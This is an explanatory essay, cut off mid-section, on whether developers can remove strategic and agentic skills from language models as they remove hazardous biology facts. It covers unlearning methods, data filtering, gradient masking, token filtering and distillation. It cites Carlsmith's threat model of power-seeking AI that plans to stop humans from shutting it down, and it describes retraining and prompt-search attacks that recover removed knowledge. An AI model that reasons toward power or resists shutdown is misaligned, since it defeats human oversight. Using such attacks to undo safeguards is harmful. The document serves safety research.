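# Removing Strategic and Agentic Skills from AI Models Compared with Removing Domain Knowledge

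## The question, the terms and the removal methods

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of documents. Most safety work on these models shapes their behaviour, for example by training them to refuse certain requests or to indicate when their answers are uncertain. Other work limits what a model is able to do. Developers can leave chosen documents out of the training data or alter the finished model, and these methods have worked fairly well for removing specialised facts about dangerous biology. It is much less clear whether they could remove a broad ability, such as planning far ahead, deceiving people or persuading them, while keeping the model useful.

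### The abilities at issue

One reason to remove strategic and agentic skills comes from arguments about AI systems that seek power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) traces the danger to systems that combine three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans toward objectives using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power. A strategically aware planner could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans. The Go program AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because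 it models only the game. A text predictor that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an agentic planner, because it is not choosing its outputs to further an objective.

A system that plans toward a goal and understands what power is useful for has a reason to acquire power, for almost any goal. If it lacks either the planning or the understanding, this particular argument for concern no longer applies.

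Carlsmith therefore treats limits on capabilities as one possible safeguard, alongside control over a system's objectives and circumstances. People can more easily anticipate and correct the behaviour of a less capable system, and such a system has more reason to accept the power humans give it. He names preventing agentic planning and strategic awareness as one option, but discusses specialisation at greater length. An AI skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, social persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous than a general system and comparably useful for curing cancer.

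He is not especially hopeful about it, though. Employers value generalists in many jobs, specialised systems may cope badly when the task changes, and a well-coordinated set of narrow systems can end up acting as one general agent. A narrow system can also do great harm within its niche, for example if it excels at breaking into computers and copying itself. Any safeguard that relies on limits must also withstand strong incentives to scale capabilities up. The available training methods push toward generality too. Developers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text model, on a wide range of text before tuning it for particular tasks such as coding, and they still work in roughly that order. A narrow model will therefore usually begin as a general one, and developers will have to remove skills or knowledge from it.

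In a later essay, Carlsmith divides the planning condition into the ability to plan and having a plan drive the model's outputs. A model can meet the first part without the second, and only the second makes for the dangerous kind of agent. He regards each precondition of power-seeking as a possible point of intervention, and thinks people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that lack some of them. He also thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the preconditions, which makes removal more pressing than prevention.

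### Knowledge, skills and dispositions

Knowledge here means specific facts a model can state, such as the temperature at which a certain enzyme stops working. Models usually learn such facts from a small share of their training documents. A skill is a procedure the model can carry out on new inputs, such as multiplying two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. A disposition is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do, so a model that can write insults but rarely does has the ability without the disposition.

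An early list of what developers might want to remove from a model left out the middle category, skills. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed only facts and tendencies. Thomas Kwa replied that the list was missing "algorithms for doing things". Kwa wrote that GPT-4's ability to program does not reduce to a list of facts, yet removing it seemed possible. scasper then added skills to the list, and remarked that research on editing models had mostly dealt with facts, while research on editing their internal activity had mostly dealt with tendencies. scasper knew of little work on editing skills.

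Of Carlsmith's properties, strategic awareness looks much like knowledge, at least the part that concerns a system's own situation and the people who oversee it. Agentic planning is a skill combined with a disposition to let plans govern behaviour. Advanced capability could be almost any mixture of knowledge, skills and dispositions.

### Training, and the places to intervene

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this across a whole collection of texts. Fine-tuning continues this training on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning,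 the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so nobody has to supply a document that shows the right behaviour.

The later stages of training seem to change a model less than one might expect. scasper reviews several studies, mostly from 2023, and compares fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around general-purpose mechanisms built during pretraining. In one of those studies, ten examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. This is a bad sign for any removal method that consists of a little more fine-tuning.

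Data filtering avoids the problem because developers remove the unwanted documents before pretraining. However, a model may still learn a harmful ability from documents that look harmless, and a model trained on strictly curated text may be too weak to be useful.

Unlearning by fine-tuning starts from the finished model and two collections of examples, a forget set of what the model should lose and a retain set of what it should keep. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, survey the variants. The most direct is gradient ascent, which runs the training update backwards on the forget set $F$, so as to maximise

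$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

that is, to make the model with weights $\theta$ as surprised as possible by the correct continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$. Done naively this wrecks unrelated abilities too, so researchers commonly add a term that penalises drift from the original model's predictions on the retain set. Representation misdirection acts on the network's internal activity instead: when the text concerns the forbidden subject, training pushes the activity at a chosen layer toward random noise. Another variant fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and subtracts that difference from the original. Or one can fine-tune on doctored documents, as Eldan and Russinovich did when they swapped every name in the Harry Potter books for a generic counterpart.

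Ablation switches off part of the network, such as the neurons that contribute most to some output. Researchers use it to remove skills or knowledge and to find out what a part does. A steering vector is a direction that the operator adds to the model's internal activity while it runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. It does not change the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the vector.

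Distillation trains a second model to imitate the outputs of the first. If the imitation covers only the tasks the developer cares about, abilities outside those tasks should tend not to transfer. In scasper's terms, this is a whitelist because the developer specifies what to keep, while forget-set methods are blacklists. This is appealing for broad abilities such as planning, because nobody has to define them in order to leave them out. But if the wanted tasks involve planning, the outputs will display it and the second model can learn it from them.

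### What "unlearning" promises

Unlearning began with a narrower purpose. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) traces it to 2015 work by Cao and Yang on removing the influence of particular training data without retraining the whole model. Much of the demand came from privacy law, because people with a right to have their data deleted may also want it removed from models trained on it.

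That purpose has an exact definition, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, set out in order to defend it. Let $D$ be the training data, $F \subseteq D$ the forget set, and $R = D \setminus F$ whatever is left. Training involves chance, so each dataset yields a probability distribution over possible models; write $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ for the distribution that results from training on $R$ alone. An unlearning procedure takes the model trained on $D$ and returns an altered model $\Theta'$. It is exact if

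$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

and approximate if the distance between the two distributions, under some stated measure, is at most a tolerance $\tau$. One popular measure comes from differential privacy. For any set of outcomes, the probability under either model may exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability under the other by no more than $\delta$. Whatever the measure, the standard of comparison is always a model that never saw $F$.

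Yoon and colleagues argue that much of the work now called unlearning aims at something else. Some methods lower the probability of certain outputs, scramble the model's internal activity on certain topics, or overwrite facts. Others train the model to decline or filter the finished system's output. These methods often do well on benchmarks, many of which count a model as having "forgotten" if it fails to reproduce a reference answer. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on such a benchmark, while a model retrained on $R$ might still get some answers partly right and score lower.

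Yoon and colleagues address two sensible objections. The first is that retraining a frontier model to obtain the comparison is often prohibitively expensive. They answer that researchers should then name a proxy or claim less. The second is that if the danger is a user extracting instructions, a model that reliably does not answer is good enough. They largely grant this where output control is the only aim. This reasoning does not apply well to the abilities that worry Carlsmith, because his concern is that the system itself will use them, and blocking its answers does little to prevent that if it still plans.

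*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* shows how broad the looser usage is. Li, Sun and Weng (2025) report that queries requiring the same skill cluster together in one of the model's internal spaces. One of their two methods draws a box around the cluster for a skill, such as Python programming, and has the model abstain whenever a query falls inside it. For most of the skills they tried, performance on the target skill fell by more than 80 per cent in relative terms, and performance on everything else fell by less than 10 per cent. These are good results for blocking access to a skill, but the method involves no training and leaves the skill in the weights.

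That outcome is usually called suppression, meaning that an ability no longer shows in the output but remains inside the model. To distinguish it from removal, researchers use a relearning test, in which they retrain the altered model on some of the removed material and measure how fast the ability returns. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) describes a careful version that Roger developed with Aghyad Deeb. They retrain the model on some of a set of independent facts it should have lost, then test it on the others. Because the facts are independent, the retraining cannot teach the held-out ones, so if accuracy on those rises, the model still contained the information. On three datasets, no removal method they tried came close to halving the accuracy on held-out facts after retraining.

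After the researchers corrected an error in a fourth dataset, of random names and birthdays, retraining recovered none of the removed facts, unlike in the other three. The researchers had added those facts to the model by fine-tuning. Roger suggests that facts added this late may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, and that tests on them can make a removal method look better than it is. One reader objected that even perfect removal might leave a gap matching the missing subject, which a little retraining would quickly fill. Roger replied that a gap so easy to fill would not reassure anyone worried about misuse.

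The relearning test is harder to interpret for skills than for knowledge. Practice on half of a set of multiplication problems also teaches the other half, so even a model that had lost the skill completely would recover some of it. The informative measure is how quickly the model recovers compared with a filtered baseline, which is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. For a skill such as planning, it is not obvious how to build that baseline.

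### Why a skill has no clear forget set

The formal definition needs a set $F$ that somebody can write down, which is easy for one person's medical records. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that removal in the strict sense applies to discrete pieces of data before training, and not to patterns that a model has derived from many of them. In their example, a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman could still produce a passable Spiderman from the remaining data, such as photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form would probably prevent this, but it would also remove much that nobody meant to lose.

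Planning is a harder case than Spiderman because it turns up in recipes, chess commentary, military history, bug reports and most novels, and hardly any of these documents is *about* planning. If $F$ is narrow, containing only textbooks on strategy for example, nearly all the evidence stays in place, and widening $F$ to cover the rest would make it nearly as large as $D$. Barez and colleagues describe a general pattern in which attribution becomes steadily harder. One can trace a memorised sentence to its source documents, a piece of common knowledge with more effort, and an ability that arises from combining several basic competences hardly at all. In a comment on scasper's post, the user aog had made much the same point about hazards. One can delete identifiable dangerous documents before training, but it is harder to remove a danger that a model can assemble from textbooks that are each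 innocuous.

When a model has improved a skill through reinforcement learning, the relevant training material is a record of its own scored attempts, which filtering documents does not remove.

The retraining definition also lets a perfectly unlearned model keep a skill that the forget set teaches, which looks odd from the standpoint of safety. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a competence that a model owes to the forget set but that extends beyond the examples in it. Suppose a company trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and now has to unlearn it. If that material made the model better at mathematics in general, true unlearning must remove that improvement too. But if the model would have learned the skill from $R$ anyway, a perfectly unlearned model keeps it. Someone could therefore delete a thousand books on strategy, satisfy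 the definition, and still have a model that plans as well as before.

### Entanglement, and the case against it

Two abilities are entangled when they share data, weights or component steps, so that removing one damages the other. Entanglement is the main general reason to doubt that broad abilities can be removed without damaging others. People use the idea to make three different claims.

Sometimes the claim is only that one ability serves both good and bad ends. Barez and colleagues give the example of software vulnerabilities, where a model that no longer understands them may fail to avoid them in the code it writes. Better removal techniques can't help with this, because the harmful ability and the useful one are the same, so the developer can only decide whether removing it is worth the loss. It may well be for a few specialised facts about pathogens, but it would be hard to convince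 anyone who uses a model to run a project that this is true of planning. Some apparent cases, however, involve two different abilities. Commenting on scasper's post, RogerDearnaley noted that deceiving people and noticing deception are separate skills, though they overlap. He found it hard to see how filtering documents could impair the first without impairing the second, but thought that methods which edit the model might.

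A stronger claim is that different abilities depend on shared parts of the model. Barez and colleagues argue that knowledge is typically localised, while capabilities emerge from many pieces of knowledge working together and so are spread across the model's weights. If so, removing one capability would damage others. They support this more with argument than with measurement, but experiments that trace the data and weights behind reasoning can test it directly. Removal could also become less damaging if developers find more precise tools or train models whose abilities share fewer parts.

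The remaining claim is that a model can re-derive what it has lost. If it has lost fact C but kept A and B, and C follows from A and B, it can work C out again. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) starts from the finding that unlearned facts can often be recovered this way, through several steps of reasoning over related knowledge. It proposes mapping the routes by which the model could reach the fact, then cutting the smallest set of links that closes them all. This may work for a single fact, but it also deletes true and harmless knowledge. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about abilities. For example, a model might rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts. Unlike the other two difficulties, this one gets worse as models get better at reasoning.

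Roger, however, argues that skills also depend on information. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing recursive functions, which call themselves, requires knowing patterns that the models of 2024 could not have reinvented from scratch. If developers can remove facts, they can also remove this information, and the model should lose the skill with it. The argument holds only if the model cannot reinvent what it has lost, and this has become less likely as models have learned to reason at length before answering. Roger concedes that some abilities cannot be robustly removed this way and expects their number to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

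A commenter on Roger's post went further, suggesting that some skills might even be easier to remove than knowledge. Research on the inner workings of networks suggests that memorised facts and learned skills use different kinds of circuit. In a few cases researchers have found the circuit for a skill and edited it directly, but they have so far been unable to do the same for large collections of unrelated facts.

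Both arguments are strongest for a skill like programming in Python, which has its own notation and appears in documents that are easy to recognise. Planning has neither advantage, and anyone applying Roger's argument to it would first have to specify which information to remove.

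## Hazardous biology: removing specialised facts

Researchers have already specified which information to remove for hazardous biology. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A consortium of academics and technical consultants developed the questions at a cost of more than $200,000.

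The questions measure hazardous knowledge only by proxy, because a public exam on building weapons would help people build them. The writers instead asked about knowledge that precedes the dangerous material, is closely related to it or is one component of it. For instance, research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a step toward developing new ones, so a model that lacks knowledge of the first should largely lack knowledge of the second. The writers also favoured offensive over defensive knowledge, so that a model could lose the offensive knowledge and still explain laboratory safety.

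The WMDP paper withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test. The model tested scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. A low WMDP score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model lacks the more dangerous facts too. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a model may know the facts but lack the reasoning, which WMDP doesn't test, to combine them into the steps of making a weapon.

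### Unlearning with RMU

The same paper introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method mentioned earlier that pushes a layer's activity toward noise. Let $h(t)$ be the activity at one chosen layer of the model when it processes token $t$, and let $h_0(t)$ be the activity at the same place in an untouched copy. Before training starts, the researchers draw a random direction $u$ and keep it fixed. On texts $x$ from the forget set $F$, training minimises

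$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right],$$

where $c$ sets how strong the activity should become. Later layers can do little with so strong and uninformative a signal. On the retain set, training minimises the corresponding average of $\lVert h(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2$, which holds the activity where it was. The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

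The forget set for biology contained research papers behind the questions but not the questions themselves, and RMU still generalised from the papers to the questions. Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, or weights, answered 63.7 per cent of the biology questions correctly before RMU and 31.2 per cent after, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. The larger Yi-34B fell from 75.3 to 30.7 on the biology questions and lost two points on MMLU. Three older unlearning methods did much worse. One barely changed Zephyr's biology score but cut its MMLU score to 44.7 and badly damaged its ability to hold a conversation.

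RMU did most of its damage to knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Zephyr kept its college biology and college computer science but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues attributed this to the retain set, which was general Wikipedia text and so did not indicate which virology was harmless. They had also assembled a retain set of ordinary biology papers, but RMU worked less well with material so close to the forget set, because the model could relearn from it what it was supposed to lose. They did not try to unlearn hazardous chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

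Li and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned model still contained the facts. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activity recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for prompts that get past a model's refusals succeeded on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The researchers concede, however, that a method that alters three layers may hide knowledge more than remove it. They exclude retraining from the threats they consider because, they argue, a company serving a model from its own computers can always apply RMU as the last step.

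That defence does not cover models whose weights anyone can download. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attacks on safeguards added after pretraining and found that several hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, consistently undid the safeguards. Roger's tests with held-out facts had suggested the same. WMDP accuracy is nevertheless still commonly used to evaluate new unlearning methods. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), for example, reports it for Zephyr-7B alongside MMLU, though neither score can show whether the knowledge has only been suppressed.

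### Leaving the documents out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the facts out of the pretraining data. They had a language model go through the WMDP forget papers and extract technical terms unlikely to appear in ordinary prose. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, passed without further checks. A small classifier can then estimate whether the others contain the unwanted knowledge. Nearly all the labelled examples for this classifier were scientific papers, so the researchers had a model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same facts in other forms. Building and running the complete filter took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

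They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more instructive and specialised material. The strong filter discarded every document the keyword list caught in both stages. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it kept documents that the classifier classified as harmless. They replaced the discarded text with substitute or repeated text so that every model trained on the same amount.

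| Model | Documents removed (first / second stage) | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, fill-in | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 8.4% / 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 8.4% / 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The original biology questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and the multiple-choice column shows results for the remaining 868. For the fill-in version, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, with a correction for length. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, which could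 reflect remaining biology knowledge or skill at taking tests.

Filtering had little effect on general ability. Average scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading were slightly higher with the weak filter than with no filter, and slightly lower with the strong filter. However, these were not strong models. The researchers planned the training so that the unfiltered model would reach about 50 per cent on the original WMDP biology questions, and they used the rest of their compute to train filtered versions. The filters therefore had to keep out only a modest amount of knowledge, and it might be harder to keep a model ignorant if it would otherwise have become expert.

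The most impressive result came from the relearning test, in which O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on the WMDP forget papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout. The researchers estimate that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards applied after pretraining. They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that trains a model to turn its internal activity on harmful text at right angles to what it was before. Before any retraining, circuit breaking matched filtering and beat it on multiple-choice questions. But retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models gained nothing from the same retraining. Wikipedia text could hardly have taught so much specialised virology, so the circuit-broken model must still have held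 the facts.

The ten-thousand-step attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run many more. They expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Their attack used some 24,000 papers that experts had already collected for WMDP, and a set of truly dangerous documents might be much harder to assemble.

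### What a filtered model can still do

A filtered model can still use facts that somebody gives it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Experts should know the answers unaided, while laypeople should find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what it never learned, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same tool could too.

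Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstracts. The two methods complement each other because filtering resists retraining and circuit breaking resists the use of supplied facts. No combination withstood an attack that retrained the model and then supplied the abstract.

The open-book result is the study's most informative finding about removing skills. Filtering removed facts but left the model able to read a passage of technical biology and pick out what mattered, which is what a developer trying to preserve usefulness would want. A developer trying to remove a skill would instead need the model to be unable to carry out the procedure even when given all the relevant information.

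The other tests also concern facts. They do not require a model to design an experiment, correct a failed one or plan a series of steps. The models were plain text predictors with no training to act as assistants or agents.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training a model on false biology, reasoning that it would resist retraining even better than a model that lacked the knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the forget papers in two ways. One version contained errors too subtle for a layperson to notice, while the other radically changed the content and added a lot of school-level cell biology. Mixing these documents into the second training stage brought no convincing benefit and often raised WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the model exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a small change in score need not mean a change in knowledge, even on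 the carefully pruned questions.

### Reserving weights for the unwanted subject

Filters remove some harmless documents and miss some hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless. Raising the threshold for removal would keep more harmless text but also more hazardous text, and larger models may need only a little of the hazardous text to learn from it.

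Their alternative, Selective Gradient Masking, keeps all the text and controls where in the network the learning takes place. It is a form of gradient routing, a technique that Cloud and others introduced in 2024. In each layer the researchers reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Write $\theta_F$ for the reserved weights and $\theta_R$ for all the others. What happens in training then depends on how a classifier has labelled the text:

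- On text labelled as the unwanted subject, the model uses the whole network to make its predictions. The training procedure computes an update for every weight but discards the part for $\theta_R$, so only the reserved weights change.
- On text labelled as safe, the procedure sets $\theta_F$ to zero while the model makes its predictions. The rest of the network therefore learns to work without the reserved part.
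- On text with no confident label, training proceeds as usual and may change any weight.

After training, the researchers set $\theta_F$ to zero for good.

This method handles unlabelled text better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled documents on the unwanted subject, although training does not confine that learning to them. In a trial that removed Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, the rest of the network learned only about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

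In the larger trial, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which biology articles made up 3.7 per cent. They compared Selective Gradient Masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They measured how well each model predicted held-out articles and converted the result into a compute penalty, the share of training computation that an ordinary model could have skipped and still matched the model being tested. In biology the penalty was 95 to 96 per cent for the filters and 99 per cent for Selective Gradient Masking, so all three methods removed nearly all the biology knowledge and differed more in what other knowledge they damaged.

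| Method | Penalty in adjacent subjects | Penalty in general knowledge | Retraining needed to recover biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | 10% gain | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 67% | 15% gain | 92 million tokens |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 38% | 5–6% | 92 million tokens |
| RMU | not measured | not measured | 13 million tokens |

Only the strict filter removed articles on adjacent subjects, such as medicine and chemistry. The weak filter kept those articles but still made the model slightly worse at these subjects, which suggests that a model learns some of its medicine or chemistry from biology articles. The filters improved the model's general knowledge because the researchers used the freed computation to train it more on the remaining articles.

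Selective Gradient Masking resisted retraining as well as the strict filter did and caused little more than half as much damage to adjacent subjects. Compared with the weak filter, it withstood seven million more tokens of retraining and produced a few points more forgetting, but it caused more than five times as much damage to adjacent subjects. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare models at equal levels of adjacent knowledge, including models partway through training, and on that measure their method beats both filters.

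After RMU, the model recovered its biology knowledge in only 50 steps of retraining, whereas recovery took roughly seven times as many steps with the methods that act during pretraining. This difference would be expected if RMU suppresses knowledge and the other methods keep it from forming in the weights that remain.

These models are far too small to answer WMDP questions, so the results show how well a model predicts text about biology, not whether it could help someone misuse biology. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share the open-book weakness of filtering. The method still needs some reliably labelled text to start the specialisation, but one that tolerates many missing labels would be useful for a subject that is harder to recognise than biology.

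One training run also yields two models, one with the specialised knowledge before the deletion and one without it afterwards. A developer could give vetted biologists the first and everyone else the second. Li and colleagues had suggested a similar arrangement for RMU, and it is probably the best available answer to the problem that the same virology helps both attackers and vaccine designers. With the full masking described above, however, the first model learned biology inefficiently, with a compute penalty of 85 per cent in the subject. Looser masking reduced this penalty considerably and still allowed strong forgetting after the deletion.

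### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, address the same problem by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Much unwanted material is confined to a sentence or two of an otherwise harmless document, so discarding the document wastes the rest. In one version of their method, the model still reads a flagged token as context but is not trained to predict it. In the other, a placeholder also hides the token from the model.

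Rathi and Radford's models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Whether a token is medical depends on its context, since "virus" may appear in an article on influenza or one on computer security, so they trained a classifier that reads the text in both directions. To label its training data, they used a tool that breaks down another model's internal activity into describable features, and marked the tokens that strongly activated several medical features.

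The researchers varied how much text the filters removed, from 3 to 50 per cent of all tokens, in a set of models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering consistently did less harm to knowledge of biology than document filtering. The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The models span only about two orders of magnitude in computation, so the figure of 7,000 presumably comes from extending a trend line and is best treated as a rough estimate.

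Other tests gave similar results. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their biology scores fell slightly and their scores in other subjects did not fall. Token filtering cut the correctness of written answers to users' everyday health questions at least tenfold. The models still produced medical words but rarely used them properly; one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

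The retraining results were less favourable to document filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, recovering the lost medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Medicine is probably harder to filter by document than weapons-related virology, because scraps of it appear in news, fiction and advice columns. If that is the reason, the robustness of document filtering depends heavily on how concentrated the unwanted material is, and would be lowest for material spread through ordinary text.

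Token removal did not make the model harder to control in the missing subject. After some training to refuse medical questions, the token-removal model refused new ones twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests more often. The document-filtered model generalised badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model learns to refuse easily because it only has to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. As evidence, they found that filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

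The encouraging trend with model size may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses, or from material a search tool supplies. They also found that when a classifier is already accurate, small increases in its error rate make filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, but this somewhat reduces performance everywhere.

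### What developers disclose

Developers have begun to filter pretraining data for their commercial and open models, but they disclose little about how. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier companies use basic filtering as part of their safety work. Shilov and colleagues cite Google's report on Gemma 3, Meta's announcement of Llama 4, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's model card for its gpt-oss models, all from 2025. O'Brien and colleagues examined much the same documents and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how it had done so, how much it had removed, or how it had checked the result.

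Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of these released models lacks hazardous knowledge because of filtering or merely refuses to share it. The evidence that filtering removes knowledge comes from research models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers could train an unfiltered version for comparison. Anthropic researchers also published an experiment in 2025 on filtering out material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford cite it, along with *Deep Ignorance*, as evidence that filtering whole documents can work.

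### Why this target was tractable

Hazardous biology makes up a small part of the training data. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8 or 9 per cent of the documents because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For another model, they raised the classifier's threshold and removed less than 1 per cent of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for scientific facts because these are precise and appear in few documents, and less well for dispositions such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge.

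The material is also easy to recognise. Papers on viral genetics use words that are rare elsewhere, so a keyword list could pass more than nine-tenths of the web text without anyone judging what a document might teach. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier selects text about the unwanted subject, whereas an ideal one would select text that makes a model better at it. In medicine the two overlap enough for the method to work, but some text that improves the model's ability may contain none of the knowledge the classifier detects. They suggest measuring each passage's influence on the ability directly, or distilling a new model from one that has already unlearned it.

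Finally, biological knowledge can be tested with an exam. Experts can write questions with definite answers and a guessing rate of 25 per cent, then compare a treated model with an untreated one on both the target knowledge and related knowledge. Even in biology, the exam had to be corrected before its scores were very reliable. Rathi and Radford complain that the available tests for removing abilities mostly measure knowledge or require abilities that appear only in models too large for most researchers to train.

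## Multiplication, programming and tool use: removing one specific skill

Multiplication is a convenient first target for removing a skill instead of a set of facts, because an exam can test it as easily as virology and a simple program can generate millions of examples. Few researchers have tried to remove skills, however. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers and found that most unlearning concerns particular stretches of text, such as private or copyrighted passages. When the target is more abstract, researchers usually collect examples that display it and make the model unlearn those. The result then depends on how well the examples capture the skill and how little else they contain.

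### Multiplication and Korean

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough experiments, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained small models from scratch to have two abilities each, then tried to remove one. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and tried to remove the Korean. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on ordinary English text and the four operations of arithmetic, and tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The arithmetic data consisted of bare equations and templated word problems, such as ones about children sharing cookies.

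The researchers controlled the training data, so they could also build a filtered baseline for each case. One baseline was trained only on English text. The other was trained on addition and subtraction, with more English text in place of the problems that were filtered out.

They began with the best result that training on outputs could hope for. They took the model with both abilities and trained it to reproduce the filtered baseline's outputs, on the unwanted material as well as on everything else. Over all texts $x$, this training minimises

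$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

a measure of how far the student's probabilities for the next token lie from the teacher's. The measure fell almost to zero, so the student behaved like a model that had never learned to multiply. Lee and colleagues then retrained it on multiplication and division for up to 500 steps, and it recovered the skill much faster than the filtered baseline learned it. Another student copied the same teacher but started from random weights, and it relearned about as slowly as the teacher did. The Korean experiment gave the same pattern. In both cases the researchers repeated the retraining at ten learning rates, which set the size of each update, and judged every model by the attacker's best result.

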